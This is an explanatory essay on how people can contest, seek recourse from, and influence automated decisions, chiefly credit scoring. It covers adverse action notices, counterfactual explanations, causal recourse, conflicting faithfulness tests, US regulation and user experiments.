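# Contesting and Changing AI Decisions: Recourse, Appeals and Public Influence

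## How an automated decision is made and what an affected person can ask for

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer model to decide, or help decide, how an organisation treats a person. Banks use such models to grant or refuse loans, and employers use them to choose whom to interview. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a page by the US digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, also lists landlords, courts, government agencies, insurers, police and social media platforms as users. People refused this way can seldom inspect the model, and what they can do about the refusal depends on what they ask for and whom they ask.

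The affected person is the person the decision is about. The decision maker is the organisation that uses the system to decide, such as a bank, an employer or a government agency. The developer is the organisation that built the model. A large bank may be both, but the roles are often split. US lenders typically buy credit scores from a consumer reporting agency, a company that collects people's borrowing records. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, a guide for banks, the consumer reporting agency is in the best position to identify what lowered a score. A bank that turns someone down may therefore need the agency's help to explain why.

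### From a record to a refusal

A lender cannot observe in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it has to infer this from features, which are recorded facts about the person such as income or missed payments. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write the decision as a rule: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the applicant's features as the lender has them on file, p̂ is the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and τ is the approval threshold.

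The hat on p̂ marks an estimate from data on past borrowers, which may differ from the true probability, which nobody knows. The tilde on x̃ marks a file that may differ from the applicant's real circumstances, because she filled in a form wrongly or the lender stored a wrong figure. The threshold is a choice, so it cannot be true or false. With a higher threshold, the lender makes fewer bad loans but turns away more people who would have repaid.

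Consider a lender with a very small model:

score = 2 × income (in $10,000s) + savings (in $1,000s) − 4 × missed payments on file

The lender approves applicants who score 10 or more. Ana earns $40,000, has $3,000 in savings and has one missed payment on file. Her score is 8 + 3 − 4 = 7, so the lender refuses her. The score is in points rather than probabilities, but more points mean a better estimated chance of repayment.

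The score does not always decide the outcome. *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary on credit notices from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), covers lenders that decide clear cases by score and send a "gray band" in the middle to a member of staff. Lenders also change thresholds and retrain models on newer data. That data shows whether the people a lender approved repaid, but not whether Ana would have, so if refusing her was a mistake, the lender's repayment figures will not reveal it.

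### Four requests

Ana can ask for an explanation of why the lender refused her. US law requires the lender to send her an adverse action notice, a letter stating the principal reasons for the refusal. Hers would probably cite "delinquent credit obligations". One acceptable way to pick the reasons, according to the CFPB commentary, is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed and list the factors on which she falls furthest behind. If those people average $40,000 in income, $3,500 in savings and 0.2 missed payments, Ana loses nothing on income, half a point on savings and 3.2 points on missed payments. The lender does not have to tell her these numbers or how a factor counted against her. For example, it may write "length of residence", even though "too short a period of residence" would be clearer.

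Ana can also ask what would get her approved next time. Recourse is an action a person can take to obtain a favourable decision in future. Ana is 3 points short, so another $3,000 in savings or another $15,000 in income would be enough. The missed payment was the main reason for the refusal, but if she really missed it, it offers no recourse because she cannot go back and pay on time.

This happens in larger models as well. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, the paper that made recourse a formal topic in machine learning, note that the actions that change a prediction do not reflect the principal reasons for it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, give a starker example. A bank's model rejects a 65-year-old applicant mainly because of age, as the applicant is too close to retirement. Advice to carry $50,000 less debt and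 earn $20,000 more a year is useful because the applicant can act on it, but it hides the reason for the rejection. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, conclude that recourse is a form of recommendation rather than explanation.

Ana can also ask the lender to overturn the refusal because it is wrong, which is called contestation. For example, her file may say she paid late when she paid on time. There are other grounds, but all of them concern a decision the lender has already made. A decision is contestable if the affected person can get both grounds for challenging it and a procedure for having it reviewed and overturned.

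Finally, Ana can ask the lender to change how the system works, which is a request to steer it. She might argue that one missed payment should subtract one point instead of four. Under that rule she would score 10 and get the loan. Other applicants would get loans too, so the lender cannot treat her request as a matter between the two of them. If the lender bought the model, it may also need the developer's agreement.

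In ordinary English, having recourse means being able to dispute something. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh complain that computer scientists use the word for advice on changing oneself, which gives that advice ethical credit it may not deserve. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, keep the broad meaning and divide it into "appeal", which covers disputes over faulty data, and recourse "narrowly conceived", which covers the rest. Machine learning researchers now usually use the narrow sense.

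These requests entered law and research at different times. The U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, part of the Fair Credit Reporting Act of October 1970, obliges a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report to notify that person. Consumer Compliance Outlook says the notice is meant to let people find and correct false information, which is a step towards contestation. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* entitled every refused applicant to a statement of the specific reasons from March 1977. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 gave people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that the GDPR nonetheless did little to help people understand, contest or alter decisions. They proposed statements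 of the form "with an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" to serve all three aims. Most of the technical work since then has been on helping people alter decisions. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, list four methods from before Wachter and colleagues' paper, the oldest from 2014, and more than fifty from the three years after it. Computer scientists have given far less attention to contestation. Freiesleben and colleagues blame a lack of formal definitions, and add that decision makers have little incentive to hand out evidence against themselves.

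### Accepting a decision and disputing it

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the clearest account of how these requests differ. People seek recourse to change a future decision, and they contest to change a past one. A person who seeks recourse assumes that the decision was unproblematic and that the advice accurately reflects the model, so the person and the institution can cooperate. A person who contests a decision believes that something went wrong. This makes the relationship adversarial, because an institution whose error comes to light may lose trust or face liability.

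Huang and Grote set both apart from justification, which concerns the use of the model as a whole. In justification, developers and decision makers must show through testing and audits that the model is reliable and its use defensible. In contestation, the affected person has to find the error. A model can pass a demanding test of reliability and still be wrong about a particular person, since one that is right 95% of the time is wrong about one person in twenty. Steering, like justification, concerns the system as a whole, but it demands a change in the system and not only assurance about it.

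How much this distinction matters becomes plain if Ana's refusal is correct in one version of the story and wrong in another.

Suppose first that Ana did miss the payment, that the rest of her file is accurate, and that the model's estimate for people like her is sound. The refusal is then correct in a limited sense, but she might still have repaid, since any threshold excludes some people who would. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore distinguish a decision that matches what the features warrant from one that matches how the person would have behaved. Ana has no error in the record to contest, but she can save $3,000 and apply again. Wachter and colleagues were considering such cases when they observed that accurate decisions can be unfavourable, and that a person may then prefer to change her situation and ask for a new decision.

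Recourse is the right request here as long as the lender doesn't change its rule. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of a student who spends a year retaking classes to reach the grade average required for a computer science major, then finds that the cutoff has risen. If Ana's lender raises its threshold to 11 while she saves, her new score of 10 will not be enough.

Now suppose that she paid on time and the missed payment on file is false. Her score should have been 11, and the lender should have approved her the first time. The advice to save more still works:

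| Ana's savings | False missed payment on file | File corrected |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 7, refused | 11, approved |
| $6,000 | 10, approved | 14, approved |

In both cases, the lender sends the same advice and approves the same applicant some months later. But the false entry is still in Ana's file, and because of it she needs $6,000 in savings to pass instead of $2,000. Her score only just meets the threshold, so a threshold of 11 would exclude her again, although her true score is now 14. Another lender that reads the same file may refuse her for the same reason. If the entry came from a fault in how the lender or the agency matches payments to people, other customers have false entries too, and those who follow the advice successfully have less reason to complain.

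Huang and Grote argue that recourse alone does not uncover or correct the errors a system may be making, and that it assumes it is up to the affected person to change. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh illustrate this shift of responsibility with a fire that spreads through an apartment building because the developer violated regulations by using flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed several fountain walls instead. The tenants could even act on this in their next apartment. Telling them this would still be absurd, because they were not at fault.

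Ana may still have good reasons to take the workaround. Wachter and colleagues point out that a challenge can be too costly or too unlikely to succeed, and someone who can save $3,000 by spring may prefer that to a dispute of uncertain length. However, the workaround would not help other people who have false entries in their records.

A lender could offer both routes at once. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano drafted a letter that lists the changes that would bring approval, invites applicants who believe they already meet those conditions to appeal, and gives everyone else a date by which to make the changes. This is better than advice alone, but it could still fail Ana. If the letter lists only things she can change, it will mention savings of $6,000. She knows she doesn't have $6,000, so she has no reason to appeal, and the missed payment wrongly recorded against her never comes up. Huang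 and Grote find the same problem in the case of Aisha, a mortgage applicant whose debt-to-income ratio the bank has wrong. Nothing guarantees that the explanation she receives will expose the mistake. They propose that the bank should show applicants the record it holds and ask them to confirm that it is right.

Even a bare list of reasons can help a person find an error in a decision. In *Sayers v. General Motors Acceptance Corp* (1981), a case before a federal court in Missouri, the lender had sent a form letter in 1979 giving two reasons for refusing a woman credit. The first was "delinquent credit obligations", and her credit history showed many. The second was "foreclosure, repossession, suit or bankruptcy". Her history contained none of these, although a joint account with her husband had gone to a collection agency. Correcting the false reason might not have won her the loan, given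 the delinquencies. But the letter let her see the error, which advice to save more would not have done.

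## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes how the recorded facts about a person would have had to differ for the decision to change. Ana's lender could give her three: it would have approved her if she had $15,000 more in income, if she had $3,000 more in savings, or if she had no missed payment on file.

These statements differ in how well they serve Wachter and colleagues' three aims: understanding a decision, contesting it and changing the next one. She can act on the statement about savings and check the one about the missed payment against her bank records. She would need to see all three to get much sense of how the lender weighs an application.

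She does not need to know how the model works to use any of them, which was much of the appeal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network as an example, and even that had 941 weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. A list of those weights would mean nothing to an applicant.

### Searching for the smallest change

To train a model, developers usually adjust its weights until its outputs match what happened to people in past data. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust one person's data instead, until the output reaches the desired value. They look for the altered record x′ that minimises

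λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual record, x′ is the altered record, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output she wants. The first term is a penalty for missing y′, weighted by λ, and the second is the distance between the two records. When λ is small, the search barely changes the record and the output stays too far from y′, so Wachter and colleagues raise λ and solve the problem again until the output is close enough.

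For Ana, y′ is the passing score of 10. Suppose the search may change only her income and savings, and measures distance in the model's units, where one unit is $10,000 of income or $1,000 of savings. With λ at 1, the best record has $13,750 more income and scores 9.75. With λ at 10, it has $14,875 more and scores 9.975. As λ rises further, the increase in income approaches $15,000. Savings don't change, because a unit of income adds two points and a unit of savings adds only one.

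A model this simple doesn't need a search, but the same procedure works on a neural network. There, the search can get stuck on a change that is better than any slightly different one but isn't the smallest overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as further explanations of the same decision.

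To find a counterfactual, the lender has to run the model many times, and the optimiser in the paper also uses the rate at which the output responds to small changes in the input. The applicant doesn't need to see inside the model, but she has to trust that the lender ran the search properly and passed on what it found.

### What counts as near

Even with the same model and the same circumstances, Ana's nearest change depends on how the lender measures distance. In the model's units, the extra income is nearer, at 1.5 compared with 3 for the extra savings. If the lender measures in dollars, the savings are nearer, because she needs only $3,000 more in savings compared with $15,000 more in income.

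The missed payment complicates the comparison further. In the model's units, it is nearer than either of the other two changes, and a search that can alter it would propose a quarter of a missed payment, which brings her score to exactly 10. The developer has to restrict the search to whole numbers to get a sensible answer. If distance is measured in dollars instead, there is no obvious way to measure it for a missed payment.

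Wachter and colleagues suggest taking the scale from the data. They divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over features of |change in the feature| / MAD of the feature

A change then counts as small if people differ a lot on that feature. If the MAD is $10,000 for income and $1,000 for savings, income is still Ana's nearest change, at a distance of 1.5 compared with 3 for savings. If the other applicants' savings vary more, with a MAD of $5,000, savings become the nearest change, at 0.6. So Ana could get different advice because different people applied. The formula also fails for missed payments if more than half of the applicants have none, because the MAD is then zero. The developer then has to choose another scale.

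Measuring distance by adding up the sizes of the changes, rather than their squares, tends to produce counterfactuals that change only one or two features. With squared changes in the model's units, Ana's nearest counterfactual would be $12,000 more income and $600 more savings. This is as true as the others but harder to explain.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the measure matters with data on US law students. Their network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and they asked what would bring a student's prediction up to the average. For one black student, the answers were:

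| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the actual record) | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Squared changes in raw units | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared changes, adjusted for spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Plain changes divided by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

US grade averages normally stop at about 4, so the first answer is impossible. The search returned it because two grade points are numerically a smaller change than five exam points. The change of race in every row shows that the prediction depended on race. If race had stayed the same, the prediction could still have depended on it, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts a decision depends on.

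The idea of a smallest change comes from philosophers' discussions of the "closest possible world", and they never agreed on how to measure closeness. Wachter and colleagues described their measure only as a sensible first choice, and they thought that several varied counterfactuals would often help a person more than the single nearest one.

### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that counterfactual explanations are useful only under conditions that people easily overlook. One is that the spread of the data can put different features on a common scale. In their example, one lender's data make an extra year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, while a competitor's data make it equivalent to $10,000. Neither figure measures how hard it would be for the applicant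 to gain the extra year or the raise. The money, effort or time required would be a better measure, but these differ from person to person, and the lender does not know them.

Another assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. This is often true. Someone who needs fewer lines of credit, for example, can cancel a card. "Increase your income" is less clear, since it could mean a new job, a raise or longer hours, and these take different amounts of time. Wachter and colleagues also applied their method to diabetes, and told one woman what her risk score would be if her two-hour serum insulin level were 154.3. She can't set her insulin level directly, so she would still need a doctor to tell her how to reach that level.

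The advice also assumes that everything else stays the same, but real actions seldom change only one thing. Suppose Ana's lender also gave half a point for each year in the current job. Ana has been in hers for four years and is still three points short. A new job paying $15,000 more would add three points for income but take away two for length of employment, so the lender would refuse her again. If she stayed for two more years, a raise of $10,000 would be enough. If the lender's letter mentioned only income, she would have no reason to think that length of employment mattered.

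Wachter and colleagues knew that they were treating features as independent. They defend this partly by arguing that a counterfactual also helps people look for mistakes in their records, and a mistake in one entry need not affect the others. This is a fair defence in the case of Ana's wrongly recorded missed payment, but not when the counterfactual is used as advice, because Ana cannot raise her income without changing other things in her life.

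Advice that helps someone get a loan can be bad for them in other ways. Barocas and colleagues mention a person who wants to change jobs for better health insurance. It would be foolish to stay in the old job just because a lender rewards length of employment. Similarly, a higher income may be worth pursuing even if saving is the quicker way to a loan, since income also helps with other parts of life. A lender could take these effects into account only by learning about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to respect their choices.

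Finally, the model has to stay the same while the applicant acts. Barocas and colleagues point out that if many borrowers follow the advice, the data change and the lender retrains the model. They report that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if its model has changed. Each further step in the recommended direction also has to improve the applicant's chances. This is true of Ana's model, but another might score people with two to four years in a job above people with five or more, so someone told to stay longer could stay too long. Loans also come at different interest rates. Advice on getting a loan at a high rate may not show an applicant how to get one at a low rate, and the lender chooses which of the two to explain.

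The lender can fix some of these problems. It can honour its advice until a stated date, and it can build a model in which more savings never reduce anyone's chance of approval. It is much harder to know how much of a burden a change would be for a particular person, or what else it would affect.

Newer search methods partly address this by adding terms to the formula. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) penalises changes that break fixed rules, such as a falling age or a new degree with no time spent earning it, and adds softer penalties based on causal relations that an algorithm infers from the data. Two further terms account for how many features change and whether the altered record resembles those of other people. This should remove absurd advice, such as getting a degree in two months. But the added terms describe what is possible or usual for people in general, so the method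 may still suggest a change that Ana can't make.

A lender could instead offer many counterfactuals, or an online tool for trying out changes, and let applicants choose using what they know about their own lives. But Barocas and colleagues argue that enough counterfactuals will reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret. A few are enough for a model as simple as Ana's. The statements about income and savings already show that the lender values one dollar of savings as much as five dollars of income.

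### The reasons US lenders give

US lenders do not have to give counterfactuals. According to the CFPB commentary, the principal reasons in an adverse action notice must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as "age of automobile". It can list any number of reasons, though according to the commentary more than four are unlikely to help. Regulation B, which implements the credit discrimination statute, does not let lenders answer that an applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" (quoted in *Reg B Adverse Action*, a discussion on a bankers' forum). The first letter need not contain the reasons. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender may instead tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for the reasons, and then has 30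 days to supply them.

Ana's notice would not mention income, yet with the missed payment held fixed, her nearest counterfactual in the model's units was a change in income. Barocas and colleagues attribute such differences to purpose, because principal reasons work more like a justification of the decision and counterfactuals more like guidance for the next one.

With a complex model, the lender also needs a way to work out how much each feature counted. Two well-known methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a reference, and divides it among the features. To do this, it switches the features one at a time from the reference values to hers, and averages the change each one makes over every possible order. LIME runs the model on many slightly altered copies of her record and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.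 The weights show how much each feature matters for records close to hers.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a procedure of the SHAP type that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing notices. It groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and lists the factors with the largest shares of the difference. The choice of profile matters a great deal. The bank's researchers discuss several, but their illustration uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each feature. Besides the comparison with people who only just passed, the CFPB commentary allows one with all applicants. With invented but plausible figures for the last two groups, Ana loses these points:

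| Reference profile | Income | Savings | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just passed: $40,000, $3,500, 0.2 missed | 0 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| All applicants: $60,000, $3,000, 0.5 missed | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Favourable: $80,000, $10,000, none missed | 8 | 7 | 4 |

The missed payment is the main reason in the first row and the least important in the last, though all three rows describe the model correctly. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the passing standard, since the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an applicant rather than approved her. This seems right, and for Ana it would put the entry most worth checking at the top.

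### When tests of a good explanation disagree

When features interact, the principal reasons for a decision can remain unclear even with the right reference. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's estimated default risk, measured in log-odds, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting only the figure for credit use would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

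Researchers have devised many tests of faithfulness, meaning how accurately a notice represents the model's behavior, but these tests can disagree about which of two notices is more faithful. One test, comprehensiveness, removes the listed factors and measures how far the score moves. Another, sufficiency, keeps only the listed factors and measures how much of the score remains. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third test, which checks how well importance values predict changes in the score.

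Their credit example produces such a conflict. Removing credit use and late payments lowers the risk by 7, while removing late payments and inquiries lowers it by 5.5, so the notice that lists credit use scores higher on comprehensiveness. The notice that leaves it out scores higher on sufficiency, because late payments and inquiries still contribute 5.5 when they are the only factors kept, while credit use and late payments contribute only 3. Credit use has no effect without the short history.

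Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither test is mistaken. A faithful explanation makes a true claim about the model, but a bare list of factors could mean either that these factors were enough to make the application look bad or that the application would have looked much better without them. They think the choice should depend on what the notice is for. If it is meant to help people find consequential errors, that is a reason not to split joint effects, though they do not propose a general rule. Suppose a model imposes a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one changes nothing, so a method that tests one correction at a time would attribute the penalty to neither. Their example is hypothetical, so it does not show how often real notices hide an important error.

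The CFPB commentary lets US lenders use any method for selecting reasons that gives results substantially similar to its two examples. In a circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not pick reasons from its sample checklist when those reasons were inaccurate. In May 2025, it withdrew this circular, a related one from 2022 and dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal notice, CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not dispute the content of the documents. It also described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

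The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it survived the withdrawal. In April 2026, the agency amended the regulation. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule removes the "effects test", under which a lender's practice could count as discrimination because of its results. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The changes took effect on July 21, 2026 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026), and Shanklin and colleagues confirm that they left the notice requirements in place. Two organisations sued over the changes on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026), but the notice requirements are not part of that dispute.

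## Recourse: what a person can do to get a different decision next time

A counterfactual explanation may cite any fact on file, including facts that nobody can change, whereas recourse has to consist of things the applicant can do. Ustun and colleagues made this precise by searching for the cheapest action that leads to approval:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the person's record, f is the lender's model, and a is an action, meaning a set of changes to the record. The action set A(x) contains every action possible for that person. If none of them leads to approval, the person has no recourse as long as the lender uses that model.

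### Action sets and costs

Ana can raise her income and savings, but she cannot undo a missed payment, so her action set keeps that feature fixed. Some features can change in only one direction; for example, people can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Others, such as the number of credit cards a person has, must be whole numbers.

The developer also has to decide how much each feature can change. Ustun and colleagues recommend generous limits, since a tight limit could rule out a change that a person could really make. Generous limits also allow absurd actions, such as raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million, but these are easy to spot because they would be so hard to carry out.

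Ustun and colleagues measure the difficulty of an action, which they call its cost, in percentiles of the population. One of their measures is the largest shift in any feature. If Ana's easiest action scores 0.25 on this measure, any action that changes the decision will require her to overtake at least a quarter of the population on at least one feature. Another measure accounts for how much harder it is to climb further when few people are ahead. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income reduces the share of people who earn more by a tenth, while moving from the 90th to the 95th halves it. The measure depends on the logarithm of this reduction, so it rates the second move as more than six times as difficult.

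Neither measure reflects Ana's own circumstances, and by default both treat a percentile of income as no harder to gain than a percentile of savings. They are more useful for comparing models. Young adults often have little credit history, so lenders have less data on them. To test how this affects recourse, Ustun and colleagues trained one model on 112,500 people and another on the same data without anyone under 35, and set both to approve 10% of people. The median shift young adults needed for approval was 14 percentiles under the full model and 66 under the model trained without them.

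A lender could also send a list of actions, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset, giving the easiest action for each combination of features. For one person in their data who was refused credit, the options included a most recent payment of $790, a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one, or a payment of $515 combined with a zero balance in two of those months.

Even accurate advice can fail if the person changes something the list does not mention. If Ana saves the $3,000 but misses another payment while doing so, her score will be 6, lower than when she started. Ustun and colleagues suggest also listing the features that must not change, or asking for slightly more than the minimum as a buffer.

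Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026) note in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* that people may also carry out only part of the advice and then need new advice, which researchers call "iterative partial fulfillment". Under Ana's model, partial progress would raise her score. With $2,000 more in savings she would score 9, and another $1,000 in savings or a $5,000 raise would then be enough. Under a model that counted savings only above $6,000, the same $2,000 would not have raised her score.

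### When one change brings about another

So far, the search has treated Ana's features as independent. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that this confuses the feature values a person needs with the actions that would produce them. They search over interventions instead of altered records. An intervention sets one or more features to new values and lets any effects on other features follow.

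Suppose that each extra $10,000 of income also raises Ana's savings by $1,000. In the units of the lender's model, this means that

savings = income + u

where u stands for everything else that affects her savings. Her income is 4 and her savings are 3, so u must be −1, perhaps because she supports a relative. Now raise her income to 5 and keep u the same. Her savings become 4, and her score is 10 + 4 − 4 = 10. She therefore needs only $10,000 more in income, not the $15,000 in her counterfactual explanation.

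A search for the nearest record would have missed this, because Ana's new record differs from her old one by one unit of income and one of savings, a distance of 2, while the record with $15,000 more income is only 1.5 away. But Ana has to work only for the unit of income, because earning more also raises her savings. Saving more would not raise her income.

A plan can also fail because changing one feature changes others. Karimi and colleagues imagine rice growers who learn that a higher field would improve their yield. But if the air cools by 1°C for every 100 metres they climb, the move may not help. Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce the record it describes only if the changed features do not affect any others.

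Their approach also separates features that people can change directly from those that change only as a result of something else. Ana cannot directly change her credit score, for example, but it may improve if she saves more. Karimi and colleagues leave actions that change several features at once, such as taking a new job, for later work.

A test of the approach used German credit data. One applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The older method's advice was to wait six years. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the paper's measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, the older method's advice took 39% more effort on average than the causal method's when the lender's model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision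 tree.

The causal method could not have done worse than the older one, because its options include every workable action that the older method finds. The size of its advantage depends on equations that Karimi and colleagues themselves fitted to the data, and no applicant followed either method's advice.

In practice, a lender would need to know which features affect which, and by how much, and be sure that no unrecorded factor influences several of them at once. Karimi and colleagues concede that the true causal model is "rarely known". But they argue that any method that recommends actions relies on causal assumptions, and that older methods assume features do not affect each other.

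That is correct, but a mistake would harm Ana. If a $10,000 raise adds only $500 to her savings, she will score 9.5 and the lender will refuse her again. The cruder advice to earn $15,000 more would have set the target higher than necessary, but it would have worked. A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), takes a probabilistic approach to this problem. A lender that does not know the causal model could at least add a margin to its advice, or promise to honour it.

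### The moral case for recourse

Ustun and colleagues want models to provide recourse in lending, hiring and the allocation of social services, because people should have some control over such decisions. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give this a philosophical basis. As Sullivan and Kasirzadeh present it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People make long-term plans that matter to them, and these consist of smaller plans that depend on each other.
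2. To carry out such plans, they must be able to judge reliably which steps will work.
3. Decisions about loans and jobs are often among those steps.
4. Recourse tells people how to reverse such decisions, and it does so across a range of circumstances rather than just once.

Recourse is valuable because it lets people plan their lives. Suppose Ana wants the loan to buy a van and start a delivery business. If she knows that $3,000 more in savings will be enough to get it, she can postpone the business until spring while she saves. If a medical bill then uses up her savings, she can try to get a raise instead. Without this knowledge, she cannot tell whether to postpone the business or give it up.

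The argument's last step is its weakest, because the argument shows only that people need reliable information about their prospects, which doesn't have to be advice on how to succeed. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that knowing which options are closed also helps. The 65-year-old whom a bank refused mainly because of age could look for a different lender after learning the reason, but advice about debt would not reveal it.

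Another defence of recourse draws on the capability approach, an ethical theory that judges how well people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and be. On this view, a right to reapply is worth little to someone who cannot meet the conditions. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien use the approach to set a standard for feasible advice. Saving $3,000 may be a real option for someone who lives rent-free with parents but not for someone with the same income and three children. This standard makes recourse harder to provide, since the lender has to suggest something that the particular applicant can do.

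Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that recourse shifts responsibility to the applicant even when the model is fair and reliable. Telling a teacher who was refused a loan that an engineer would have got it leaves out discrimination by employers, the cost of retraining, and the bank's choice to score people by profession. In their view, some refusals call for an explanation at the level of society, which advice to an individual cannot give.

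Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also object that advice steers people's lives. A recommendation to cut non-essential spending requires a judgement about what is essential, and some people would not count church donations or family gatherings as optional. They think tailoring the advice to each person's values would make matters worse, because a model may allow thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision. A company free to choose among them can pick ones that hide bias, much as a researcher can try many analyses and publish the one that gives the desired result. They call this explanation hacking, and propose that developers register their method of choosing counterfactuals in advance and keep to it.

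This danger depends on who chooses. If Ana tells the lender before the search that she cannot change jobs, she narrows the options for her own reasons. But a lender that picks a counterfactual after seeing all of them can serve its own interests. Registration in advance would restrain the lender and still let Ana state her limits.

A last objection is that recourse assumes the decision was right. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh still want decision makers to give advice, but along with the main reasons for the decision. US lenders already have to give these reasons, so adding advice would take nothing away from applicants. The objection is stronger where a decision maker could give advice without reasons.

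Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reject the possible defense of recourse that any true counterfactual gives some understanding of the model. They argue that one remote possibility teaches a person almost nothing, and that understanding requires knowing which factors mattered most. However, they offer no method for finding these factors, and Shanklin and colleagues' conflicting tests suggest that there may not always be a single correct set.

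### What people do with the advice

Whether advice or reasons help people more is partly an empirical question. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three online experiments on it. Participants played career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student was rated from zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a letter explained the refusal. The participant then chose up to four courses, each worth one star, for the student to take over three semesters before reapplying.

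Participants also had to get each student accepted quickly, because the students were struggling to pay rent and might have to drop out. They earned a bonus of up to 10 cents for each acceptance, which shrank the longer it took. The timetable was not among the model's inputs, so the advice in the letters did not reflect it. In some tasks the student could follow the letter's advice in two semesters. In others this took three, although different courses would have led to acceptance in two.

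Each experiment compared a ranked list of the three most important skills with another format: a single counterfactual in the first, a bar chart of how much each skill counted in the second, and a pair of counterfactuals in the third. After excluding people who failed attention checks, Upadhyay and colleagues analysed data from 100, 100 and 102 participants, each of whom used both formats. The table gives the results for the ranked list in brackets. The semester figures are averages over successful applications.

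| Format | Accepted | Semesters, timetable fits advice | Semesters, timetable conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% (77.2%) | 2.00 (2.08) | 2.90 (2.47) |
| Bar chart | 81.0% (79.2%) | 2.09 (2.06) | 2.62 (2.52) |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% (72.3%) | 2.00 (2.01) | 2.95 (2.36) |

A single counterfactual did not significantly improve the chance of acceptance, and it delayed students when it conflicted with the timetable. Most participants still followed it closely in that case. Two counterfactuals raised the chance of acceptance, and they saved time when one of them fitted the timetable (2.13 semesters against 2.34). When neither fitted, participants tended to follow one anyway. About three quarters of participants in each experiment preferred the counterfactual format to the ranked list, so asking people which letter they like is a poor way to find out which one helps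 them.

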